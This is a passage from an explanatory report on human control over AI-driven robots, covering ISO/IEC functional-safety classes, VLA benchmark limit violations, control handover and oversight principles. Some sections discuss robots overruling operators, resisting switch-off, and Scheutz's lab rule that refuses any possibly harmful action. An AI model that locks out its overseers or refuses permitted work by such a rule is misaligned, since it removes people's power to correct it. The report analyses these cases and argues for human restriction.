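One robot can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

How much the class matters depends on where designers use the technology. At usage level A, it is part of the safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only to help develop that system, and at level C it can affect a safety function indirectly. Levels A and B are each subdivided by whether the AI can make automated decisions. At level D, designers have separated the AI from the safety function so that it cannot affect it. In 2024, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods for Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, the concepts of existing standards apply to every class, and the ISO/IEC example allows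 the AI to continue learning in operation only at this level.

This classification can accommodate the learning humanoids that worried Veruggio. Under run-time assurance, a separate system that the learned controller cannot influence keeps the robot within limits, so nobody has to guarantee the controller itself. The guarantee covers only those limits, and a robot may still make mistakes within them, such as fetching the wrong medicine.

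TR 5469 contains information rather than requirements, so a manufacturer cannot obtain a certificate of conformity with it. ISO 13849-1 does not help much either, since its section on software has no specific requirements for AI. ISO/IEC are working on a successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, because, according to the British standards body BSI, existing general standards for functional safety do not cover safety-critical AI comprehensively, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as a set of requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI as a development tool. The third part, which will contain examples, was at the committee draft stage when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards body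 ISS's listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

### How AI-driven robots perform in safety tests

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produce movements. Developers mostly rank these models by how often they complete a task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also examined what else happened during the attempts. It tested 18 models on a simulated robot arm at a table, with 800 attempts each, and nine on a simulated kitchen robot, with 900 attempts each. Three models were tested on both robots, so the study covered 24 models in all.

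The team took its limits from safety standards, hardware ratings and similar references, not from the models' performance. For example, a robot broke a limit if its contact force exceeded 200 newtons, if it tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees, or if it moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres. A limit applied only if the robot could do the task without breaking it, so a robot was allowed to tilt a bottle when sliding it into a wine rack.

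Fifteen of the tabletop models completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet each broke at least one limit in 18–28% of attempts. In the kitchen, 38–56% of each model's successful attempts broke a limit. The kitchen model with the highest success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its tasks but stayed within the limits in only 50.1% of attempts and ranked sixth of nine for safety.

A robot can break a limit without hurting anyone, for example by pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres. The simulated scenes contained no people, and the simulator's contact forces may be inaccurate. In one kitchen task, every successful attempt by every model broke a limit, so the fault may lie in the task or the limit rather than the models. Fan and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real robot arm, where 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe. With so few attempts, the true share could plausibly be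 anywhere from 6% to 34%.

Even so, these results fall far short of the performance levels. If an attempt lasted one minute, a violation in 18% of attempts would mean about eleven an hour. The robot would exceed one dangerous failure per million hours if just one in ten million of those violations were dangerous.

The timing of the violations also matters for the 2006 rule. In the kitchen, excessive forces typically lasted no more than 200 milliseconds, with little gradual build-up. An operator would have to restrict the robot in advance, because waiting to see a dangerous push would be too late to prevent it. Tilted or displaced objects tended to stay that way for much longer, so a person would have more chance to notice them.

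Training can reduce the problem. Fan and colleagues paired one model's safe successful attempts with unsafe successful ones from the same starting position, then trained the model to prefer the safe ones. The share of attempts within the limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The gain is worthwhile, but almost one attempt in ten still broke a limit.

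*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tests unfamiliar inputs more directly. The benchmark has 66 base scenarios, in which the researchers separately varied the scene, the wording of the command and the robot's view. Changing the scene or the view reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording did. Weaker models also failed more dangerously than the strongest ones. Designers therefore cannot assume that a robot will act cautiously in a situation it can't handle.

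### Robots that estimate their own uncertainty

The rule would be easier to apply if a robot could signal that its output had become unreliable. The simplest signal is the confidence score that many networks produce with each answer. Engineers call these scores calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers scored at 90% are correct. Training a network to give correct answers does not by itself produce calibrated scores, and a network can give a high score to its answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

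Another method is to train several networks and measure how far they disagree. Disagreement is a good reason for caution, but agreement can be misleading because networks with similar training can make the same mistake. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that inputs designed to fool one network often fool others with a different structure, and that combining diverse models does not always protect against such inputs.

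Drift detectors compare the conditions a robot encounters in use with those it encountered in training. They usually need multiple observations to distinguish a real change from ordinary noise, so they are better suited to gradual changes, such as a camera lens getting dirty, than to sudden ones, such as a child running into the room.

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose someone asks a robot for "the bowl" and there are several on the table. Developers first collect 99 earlier requests with known right answers and score how badly the model's output fitted each answer. If they will accept an error rate of 10%, they use the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. In a new situation, the robot lists every bowl whose score is no larger than the cut-off. The list will include the right bowl at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, because a poor model leaves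 more bowls on the list. If only one bowl is listed, the robot fetches it; otherwise it asks which one the person wants.

This guarantee holds only if the new requests are of the same kind as the earlier ones, which the 3/n calculation also assumes. It is also an average, so the robot may be right nearly always in tidy kitchens but much less often in cluttered ones. Low error rates need a lot of data, and for a rate of one in a million, developers would need at least 999,999 earlier requests. With fewer, the method keeps every bowl on the list, so the robot always asks.

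Any alarm is less useful when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of a robot's next 10,000 grasps would fail, and an alarm catches 90 of them but also goes off for 5% of the good grasps. The alarm would stop the robot 585 times, 495 of them unnecessarily, and miss ten failures. Operators therefore need to be able to restrict the robot even when no alarm has sounded.

They also need to understand why a robot is being cautious. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who hasn't noticed black ice on the road, can't see why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

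## Who the operator is and how control passes between person and robot

For the 2006 rule to help, an operator needs authority to restrict the robot, information about what it is doing, time to act, and a control that works. The driver on black ice has the authority, the time and a working steering wheel, but doesn't know about the ice, so taking over makes the journey more dangerous. Documents about robots use several names for the people around a robot, and most of these people have only some of the four things an operator needs.

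### Operators, users and bystanders

CERNA, a French advisory commission on the ethics of computing research, distinguishes operators from users in its recommendations, which Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017) summarise in English. An operator is a professional who knows something about how the robot works and takes part in its decisions, while a user has no special knowledge of it. In a hospital, the technician at a console is an operator and the nurse who unloads the delivery robot is a user, though the nurse is more likely to be beside the robot when it goes wrong.

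Other documents refer to deployers, who put a robot to work, supervisors, who watch it, and remote assistants, who help it from a distance. Bystanders have no role at all but happen to be nearby. In a hospital with several delivery robots, these people might have the following:

| Person | Authority | Information | Time | Working control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (hospital management) | Decides whether and where robots work | Logs and incident reports | Days | Can withdraw a robot, but not in mid-delivery |
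| Supervisor (technician) | May restrict or stop any robot | Status of every robot, in little detail | Depends on what else needs attention | Console |
| Remote assistant | May answer a robot's questions | Camera images | Starts when the robot asks | Depends on the connection |
| User (nurse) | May send a robot on errands | Sees the robot when it is close | Seconds | Stop button, if within reach |
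| Bystander (visitor) | None | Sees the robot but doesn't know its task | Often the least | Can only step aside |

The technician is the obvious operator, but the hospital could make nurses operators too by authorising them to confine a robot to one ward and showing them how. Authority is the easiest of the four to give, and time is the hardest because it depends on how fast things go wrong.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard by its severity, people's exposure to it and its "controllability", meaning how well a driver can avoid the harm by reacting in time. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that controllability presupposes an attentive driver, so it can't apply directly to vehicles at Levels 4 and 5. They propose that it should also cover the vehicle's own fallback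 and how predictable its behaviour is to others. Predictability matters most to bystanders, whose only protection may be to guess where the machine is going and get out of its way.

### A home robot with three controllers

In October 2025 the American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch statement, says that early owners get a robot that can handle basic tasks by itself. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely.

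*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes how an employee operates the robot remotely. The employee sits in the United States, sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head and steers its movements with a virtual-reality headset. They can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and then let them in, by voice or by phone. While they are connected, the light rings that the robot has in place of ears change colour. The owner can also mark rooms that the robot may not enter, and 1X promises to blur people in the employee's view.

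The owner, the employee and the company each hold part of the control:

- The owner has the most authority over daily use. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that owners can end scheduled tasks at any time. But an owner who is out at work may not know that anything is wrong.
- The employee controls the robot's movements during a session. Blurring protects the family's privacy, but it may also hide that someone looks alarmed or is about to move.
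- The company decides what the robot can do at all. It has blocked cooking at first, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. Software updates can change its abilities in every home, although nobody at the company is watching any particular kitchen.

Even an owner in the same room may be too slow to stop the robot. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second, or 80 centimetres in a tenth of a second. It gives no figure for how quickly an owner's command to stop takes effect. The robot's soft covering and light drives offer protection when the owner cannot react in time.

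In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, 1X's chief executive explains that a human operator steps in remotely when the autonomous model fails. If owners have to schedule and admit the operator, a robot that gets stuck at noon may have to wait until the evening for help. The only person there might be a visiting grandparent who has no account on the app and doesn't know what the coloured lights mean.

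It would therefore be misleading to name one person as NEO's operator. A better description states who may change what, and when.

### The ISO/IEC vocabulary of control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on the controllability of AI systems, defines control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch. A person who has a stop button but doesn't know what the robot is supposed to be doing can't make this comparison.

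A controller is an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control. An intruder is not a controller because an intruder is not authorised. A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch, a software function or a signal receiver. The span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. For NEO, the owner's span includes the schedule and the forbidden rooms, the employee's includes the arms and hands, and the company's includes the list of blocked functions.

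ISO/IEC call it engagement when a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement when the controller releases them. In a transfer of control, one controller releases the points and another takes them over. Transfer does not itself change what the robot does. For example, an employee who has just taken over NEO's arms and hasn't moved them has completed a transfer without applying any control.

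When control passes between person and robot, the robot may be unable to detect whether the person is paying attention, and the person may not know what the robot was about to do. ISO/IEC advise designers to remove this uncertainty where they can and otherwise to reduce or mitigate it. CERNA is stricter and, according to Grinbaum and colleagues, requires researchers to ensure that an operator is never mistaken about the robot's state.

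Control also has a cost, which ISO/IEC define as the resources it uses, including time and energy, together with its effects on the surroundings. For home robots, staff time could be the largest part of that cost. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, robots from the company Figure completed 56% of their trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026. If a home robot attempted ten chores a day, failed at the same 44% rate, and needed 15 minutes of an employee's time for each failure, it would fail 4.4 times and need 66 minutes of staff time a day. SMARTmania reports that 1X's factory can initially make up to 10,000 robots a year. A fleet of that size would need 1,375 employees a day, each working eight hours without a break. With fewer employees, some requests for help would go unanswered for a long time.

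As it developed, the specification became less demanding about how easy it should be to transfer control. AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) reproduces an earlier statement of purpose, under which transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The published introduction drops "easily" and describes transfer as "ideally" occurring within those limits.

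### Controllers that are not people

ISO/IEC state that the specification does not presuppose who or what controls the AI system. They also hold that an AI system cannot control itself, so they treat a controllable one as two systems, one that performs the AI's task and one that makes it controllable. The second counts as the external agent. "External" means outside the AI, so the controller could be a chip inside the robot's casing.

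As a result, a robot could be controllable in this sense even when nobody can restrict it. Suppose a warehouse robot has a separate monitor that slows it whenever a person comes near, and only the manufacturer can adjust the monitor. The robot has a controller, but the warehouse staff have no operator control. If they notice its wheels slipping on a wet floor, they can't lower its speed.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) clarifies the distinction by listing who intervenes under each type of control. Under remote control, a human intervenes, which requires a qualified operator, a two-way communication link and monitoring information. Under "design control as default", either the system or a human may intervene. Under control by "ethical code", only the system does. The paper classes all three as forms of human control, although in the last, humans contribute only by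 writing the code.

A manufacturer complies with the 2006 rule only if an operator can impose a stricter limit than the automatic controller would choose, such as a lower speed on the wet floor. Installing an automatic controller is not enough, though one is often worth having because it reacts faster than a person and without the lapses that boredom causes in people. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which allows for a controllable system that no human oversees.

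### One handover, step by step

Suppose that a home robot is carrying a full vase and finds papers covering the table where it should put it. The owner has agreed that an employee of the manufacturer may help at this time of day. A careful design might take the robot through these states:

1. Holding. The robot stops walking and steadies the vase. It does this before asking for help, so that it can afford to wait for an answer.
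2. Requesting. It sends the employee a picture and a short description of the problem. It still has control of its own movements.
3. Acknowledged. The employee accepts the request and looks around through the cameras. The robot remains in control, because answering a call is different from being ready to steer.
4. Transferring. The employee chooses to take over. The robot releases the control points for its arms and direction of travel, and the employee's equipment engages them.
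5. Confirmed. Both sides report the same controller, the robot's lights change, and only now do the employee's movements have any effect.

Step 4 is the most delicate. If the robot gives up control of its arms before the employee takes over, neither is holding the vase. If the employee takes over first, the arms may receive two sets of commands. ISO/IEC define an "atomic operation" as one that the system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. A transfer should work this way, so that if any part of it fails, the robot keeps control and goes back to holding.

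If the employee controlled the robot's balance, a lost connection could make the robot fall. The robot should therefore always balance itself, and hold still if the employee's signals stop.

If nobody answers the request, the robot could call the owner's phone after 30 seconds. After two minutes it could give up the chore, put the vase down on the nearest clear stretch of floor, and leave a message. The right times depend on the task, but the robot must already have a fallback that it can carry out without help. It must also never treat silence as permission to push the papers aside. Silence counts as consent at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which is a poor arrangement when the robot has asked because it could not determine what to do.

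A person may also step in without waiting for a request. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), which is about software agents, distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control directly. In both cases, designers have to decide whether the agent should abandon an action in progress or finish the current step, and how to reverse what it has already done. Robots have fewer ways to reverse their actions, since some physical effects, such as a spill, can't be undone. An owner who interrupts the robot while it is lowering the vase probably wants it to finish.

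### Takeover by the robot

CERNA also recommends that researchers study when a machine may take control from a human, and specify when this is allowed or mandatory. Grinbaum and colleagues ask whether a machine should prevent an operator from retaking control if workload, stress or emotion has impaired them, and whether there are objective, measurable criteria for this. They also ask whether a home robot should ever be able to stop its user from switching it off. CERNA leaves these questions open. Its recommendations are for researchers and engineers during a project, and it declined to set new ethical standards for a field that was changing so quickly.

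The roboticist Raja Chatila gave firmer advice on CERNA's work in *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics* (2015), a set of slides for a workshop in Vienna. He called for defining the conditions under which a robot takes over, because a "diminished operator" can't make good decisions, and then wrote "Always enable human takeover". The two recommendations are compatible if the robot can take over from an impaired operator but can't lock people out. A colleague, or the same operator after a deliberate second command, could then take control back.

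An absent operator is simpler to handle than an impaired one, because if nobody has touched the controls for some time, the robot can adopt its fallback without overruling anyone. To overrule an operator who is still giving commands, it must judge them unfit. Chatila also advises against letting robots make complex decisions involving judgment, and this seems to be one.

A robot's judgment of its operator is particularly unreliable when the robot is at fault. An operator has good reason to be stressed when a robot malfunctions, so a stress detector might lock them out when they most need to intervene. Veruggio's doubts about robots' evaluation of their own actions apply equally to robots' evaluation of operators.

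A better criterion is what the operator is trying to do. Someone who is drunk or panicking can do great harm by steering a heavy machine, but usually much less by slowing it down. Designers could therefore let a robot refuse an impaired operator's steering but still accept their restrictions. This would protect the power the 2006 rule gives operators, which is only to limit the robot's autonomy.

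### Robots that refuse commands

Fit and well-meaning people also give harmful commands. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, argues in Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’* (2016) that robots must sometimes disobey. In one example, someone tells a car to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it. In another, someone tells a kitchen robot to pick up a knife and walk forward when a chef is standing in front of it. The people giving these orders may not have noticed the danger, but a robot that has detected it should not go ahead.

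Scheutz's laboratory programmed a robot with a general rule that allows it to refuse any action that could possibly cause harm. This is far too permissive for ordinary use, because almost any action could, and the robot could refuse even to carry a cup of tea. A narrower rule would have to account for probabilities and context, which Scheutz acknowledges is hard. For example, throwing a ball to a child is usually fine, but the child may be planning to duck so that the ball flies out of the open window behind them.

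Refusal can also be wrong because the person has information that the robot lacks. In one of Scheutz's examples, a forgetful owner tells a robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the machine. An owner might also give that order after spilling coffee on the clean pile. Since a mistake would only mean an unnecessary second wash, the robot should say that the clothes look clean and then obey. Outright refusal makes more sense for the knife, where a mistake could be fatal and a refusal delays the person by a few seconds.

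Scheutz's examples are all commands to do something rather than to stop, slow down or stay out of a room. A robot can refuse to reverse over a dog and still let its operator restrict it at any time, so the case for refusal is not an argument against the 2006 rule. The difficult commands, such as an order to switch off collision avoidance, sound like restrictions but remove a protection.

### Devices that act before their user can

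With a powered wheelchair or a prosthetic hand, the user is also the operator, and the robot acts on their behalf. *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots* (Guptasarma and Kennedy, 2023) proposes a test for when such a device may act by itself. If the user has both the information and the time to respond, the device must do only what the user dictates. If either is missing, the device may act on its own, as a reflex does.

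Surgical robots filter out the tremor in a surgeon's hands, which is too fast for the surgeon to correct. Some experimental wheelchairs blend the user's steering with automatic steering to avoid obstacles and get through doorways. When the user has more time to react, the device can influence them without overruling them. For instance, a prosthetic arm could require a stronger signal to move towards an obstacle than away from it, which makes the safe movement easier but still allows the other.

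The justification for acting first is that the user would have wanted it on reflection. This is a safe assumption for a driver about to hit a cyclist, but less so for a wheelchair user who wants to push a door open with the footrest, which an obstacle detector may treat as a collision. Guptasarma and Kennedy note that people's preferences about wheelchair control vary widely, and hold that prosthesis users must be able to override any autonomous control. A reflex that lasts half a second and then returns control fits easily with their position, but a wheelchair that will not approach the door at all does not.

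### The case for a final human say

A person should have the last word for several reasons, even though a robot that takes over, refuses or acts first can prevent harm that one that only follows commands would cause. People can know things the robot can't sense, and they can answer for a decision afterwards, which a robot can't. An operator's mistake also usually affects one robot, while a mistake in a refusal rule affects every robot running the same software.

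These reasons are much stronger for restrictions than for other commands. Wrongly making a robot wait usually causes a delay, although stopping can be dangerous in the middle of an operation or on a motorway. Wrongly making it act may injure someone. So people should have the final say when they restrict a robot, but not always when they order it to act.

People may still disagree about what a robot should do. The owner of a home robot may want it to stop while the employee wants to finish the job. The simplest policy is for the robot to follow the more restrictive command, and for only someone with authority over that restriction to be able to lift it. Under this policy the owner can always stop the employee, and neither of them can lift the manufacturer's ban on cooking. The policy is harder to defend for a prosthetic hand, because a manufacturer that could restrict the hand remotely would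 also be restricting the person who wears it.

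## What non-binding principles say about human oversight

Since 2006, research councils, UN bodies, governments and companies have written many other non-binding texts about human control over robots and AI. Almost all of them state that people must stay responsible and that somebody must be able to step in. Few indicate when that person must reduce a machine's autonomy, a question the 2006 rule is meant to settle with its phrase about guarantees.

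### Robots or AI in general

Three of the main texts are about robots in particular. In September 2010 two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a retreat for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group drew up five rules, now usually known as the EPSRC Principles. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) republished them with only minor corrections. Like the contributors in Genoa, the group wrote for the people who design, sell and use robots. It rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, partly because they treat robots as if they were people and partly because no robot could know every way a person might come to harm.

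COMEST, a UNESCO advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, adopted a report on robotics in September 2017. According to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, the commission took up the subject on the initiative of Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned about weapons, which helps to explain the commission's interest in armed robots. In July 2024 a group of Shanghai industry and legal bodies published governance guidelines for humanoid robots. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is instead a request for legislation.

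The other texts cover AI in general and include the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group appointed by the European Commission. They also include the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which revised them in 2024. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is voluntary for member states. It covers AI in robotic systems, so it applies to a hospital delivery robot that learns or plans.

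Two texts from November 2026 are mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies and leaves the list open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, names nine states and nine companies. It also includes verification among the urgent tasks, which the Canadian version doesn't.

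On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants the G20 countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. His main worry is AI that builds better AI without human direction, so delivery robots are far from the main concern of either text.

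| Text | Subject | Who must be in control | What triggers a restriction | What people may not delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boden and colleagues, EPSRC | Robots | Humans, with one on record as responsible | Not stated | Legal and moral responsibility |
| COMEST | Robots | Humans able to take over | Possible serious harm or death | Control over the use of force |
| EU expert group | AI | Depends on the mode of oversight | Unspecified problems | Nothing named |
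| UNESCO | AI, including robots | Identifiable people or legal entities | Irreversible or life-and-death decisions | Ultimate responsibility and, as a rule, life-and-death decisions |
| OECD | AI | Organisations and people, by role | Risk of undue harm, or undesired behaviour | Nothing named |
| Shanghai | Humanoid robots | Makers and trained users | Warnings of risk | Human safety and dignity come first |
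| Government.nl, Paris Call | Frontier models | Developers, under national authorities | Not stated | Nothing named |
| 10 Downing Street | AI, mainly frontier models | "Humans" | AI "going wrong" | Control itself |

### Who must be in control

The EPSRC group states most clearly that if a robot's actions break the law, one or more human beings are always responsible, never the robot. To make those people easy to find, Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence for each robot. They reason that someone may need to stop a robot that is causing harm, and that its victims may want compensation.

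A register helps with compensation much more than with stopping the robot. The owner of a home robot may be at work when it goes wrong, and being registered doesn't give them a camera or a stop button. The group does mention off-switches, but only as an example of how designers can respect rules such as those protecting the privacy of someone in care. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, writes that when robots replace human agency, it may become harder to attribute responsibility to anyone, and that the principles may need to separate the ethics of designing robots from the ethics of using them.

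An earlier proposal, made by Robin Murphy and David Woods in 2009, took more account of people's different roles. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* reproduces its three laws. One requires a robot to respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles", and another mentions smooth transfer of control. Under these laws a robot could accept a speed limit from a technician but not from a visitor, although the designers would have to decide what each role allows.

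UNESCO requires that it always be possible to attribute responsibility to physical persons or existing legal entities, so a company can be responsible even if none of its staff are watching the robot. UNESCO also counts oversight by the public as human oversight. Public oversight makes sense for deciding whether a city should allow delivery robots on its pavements, but the public can't slow down a robot as it approaches a pram.

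The EU expert group separates three modes of oversight:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it in operation.
- With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society. They decide when and how to use it, which can mean not using it or overriding one of its decisions.

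The group conceded that intervening in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. A delivery robot that recalculates its path ten times a second goes through 288,000 cycles in an eight-hour shift, too many for anyone to approve individually.

The group also defines "on the loop" more narrowly than usual. Engineers generally use the term for supervisors who can interrupt a working system, but the group mentions intervention only at the design stage, followed by monitoring. A technician with only those powers could watch a robot head for a wet floor and be unable to slow it down. The power the 2006 rule calls for therefore fits best with the human in command. Yet hospital managers could fill that role by deciding which robots to buy, without being able to affect a delivery in progress. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not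 use the three labels.

The Paris Call gives control to the developer. According to the text on Government.nl, developers of frontier models commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", and the examples include restrictions and pauses as well as shutdowns. These measures come close to limiting autonomy, but "within their control" excludes a model that a robot maker has downloaded and runs on the robot's own computer, because the developer can't switch that copy off. The signatories acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from such models.

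### What triggers a restriction

The OECD's revised principles come closest to the 2006 rule. They call for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission an AI system if it risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour. "Safely" is a useful addition because a robot may be supporting a patient when someone decides to withdraw it. The two triggers let an operator respond to undesired behaviour they can see and also act on a risk of undue harm before anything has happened.

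A missing guarantee does not by itself meet the OECD conditions. Suppose building work has made a hospital delivery robot's map unreliable, but the robot has behaved perfectly so far. Staff should be able to restrict it at once under the 2006 rule, whereas under the OECD wording they first have to argue that the risk is "undue", and the hospital and the manufacturer may disagree about that.

The COMEST report links the need for human control to the type of robot. According to a summary by SGR, a British organisation of scientists, the commission distinguishes deterministic robots, whose algorithms make their actions predictable, from cognitive robots, which can learn from experience and from human teachers. This distinction is close to Veruggio's reason for the 2006 rule and has the same weakness, because a robot with a fixed program can also surprise people. The commission wants humans to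 be able to take control where a robot's actions could cause serious harm or death, so unpredictability alone would not be enough.

UNESCO calls for "final human determination" when a decision is understood to have an impact that is irreversible or hard to reverse, or when it may involve life and death. This can work well for software. A bank, for example, can hold back a refused loan application until an employee has reviewed it. For a robot, "irreversible" covers far too much, because even breaking a cup or spilling a drink can't be undone. The condition also depends on someone recognising the decision in advance, and a learned controller that pushes too hard for 200 milliseconds gives no one a decision to review.

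The EU expert group asks for a fallback plan in case of problems. For example, a system could switch from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one, or ask a human operator before continuing. The group doesn't specify how serious a problem must be. It does say that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A manufacturer could therefore test a robot more thoroughly or give operators more power over it. Trading one for the other is sensible for moderate risks, but not for fast movements, because an operator who can't react in time can't make up for missing tests.

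### What people may not delegate

The texts agree most closely that responsibility must stay with people. This restricts manufacturers little, since a robot can't pay damages or go to prison. Only some of the texts forbid people to delegate particular decisions to robots, which is much more restrictive.

UNESCO holds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This wording leaves room for exceptions but gives no method for telling which are justified. A strict ban would rule out automatic emergency braking, which can determine whether a pedestrian lives and is useful because the driver has no time to decide. A reasonable test might be whether a person could have made the decision in the time available, and whether nearly everybody would want the machine's action. Braking for a child passes this test, but a robot choosing which of two injured people to rescue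 probably doesn't, because people disagree about the right choice.

UNESCO also allows humans to cede control "in limited contexts", as long as the decision is theirs. This permits a hospital to let a robot run unattended at night. A person who wants a final say and a manager who has chosen to give it up can therefore both cite the text.

The EU expert group considered stronger prohibitions. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in 2019 that it had asked him to help draft "red lines", including lethal autonomous weapons and AI that people can no longer understand or control. The published guidelines describe "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger blamed industry influence. Supporters of the softer wording could reply that people don't fully understand any large neural network, so a ban on AI that people can't understand would have covered many harmless products.

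Taken literally, Burnham's principle that humans must "always" retain control has a similar problem. An inspection robot behind thick concrete may lose its radio link for several minutes, during which nobody controls it. The first guardrail published by 10 Downing Street is more practical. Under it, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. People therefore need information as well as authority, although the guardrail gives no time limit. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which would involve many people besides the operator.

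### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013, to exclude arrangements in which a person is present but makes no real difference. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise definition with two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
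- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Having a person in the loop guarantees neither condition. Suppose the roaming hospital robot, which stops at every door until a member of staff lets it through, sends its sixty daily requests to a clerk in the basement. The clerk sees a door number and an "approve" button. Nobody has explained what the robot carries or which patients are infectious, so the clerk approves every request. One morning the robot carries used linen from an infectious patient's room into a ward for transplant patients, whose immune systems are weak.

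Tracking failed even though a human approved every step. Neither the robot nor the clerk knew of the strong reason to keep the robot out of the ward, so that reason could not affect what happened. Tracing also failed, at least if the managers assumed that the clerk was checking and the designers assumed that the hospital would give the job to someone who knew the wards. It would be unfair to hold the clerk responsible, even though the clerk's name appears in the log sixty times a day.

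The hospital could solve this with fewer approvals. Each morning, an infection-control nurse who understands how the robot uses its map could close certain wards on it and accept responsibility for that choice. The robot's movements would then reflect the nurse's reasons, so for this particular danger it would be under meaningful human control even with no one in the loop to approve each door.

Tracking requires the robot to respond to the relevant reasons, but the definition leaves open which ones those are, so someone still has to decide. This is difficult when reasons conflict, for instance when a surgeon urgently needs supplies from a ward that the nurse has closed. Both conditions also come in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no minimum that an assessor could check.

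Meaningful human control also differs from operator control. A distant designer could satisfy the tracing condition, so a robot might meet both conditions even when nobody on site can restrict it. Conversely, the clerk could have a working stop button and still not know when to press it. The 2006 rule makes an important contribution to tracking because an operator who can close a ward to the robot or lower its speed can make it respond to a reason that its designers never thought of.

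McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, defines control in terms of the person and the organisation. Someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and must also have something to lose by not doing so. Most lists of what an operator needs omit this last condition. A technician whose manager praises fast deliveries and never asks about near misses has little to lose by letting a robot keep running when its behaviour is in doubt. McKee wrote about frontier AI, and the requirement to "reverse it" applies poorly to robots.

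### "Appropriate" human judgement over weapons

The 2006 rule probably doesn't cover weapons, but they are a good test of vague wording because governments have strong reasons to interpret such wording in their own favour. In 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. Human interaction with the machine may take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend partly on the operational context. The principles do not require a person to approve each attack or to be able to call one off.

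The United States has long preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which its defence policy has required since 2012. American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

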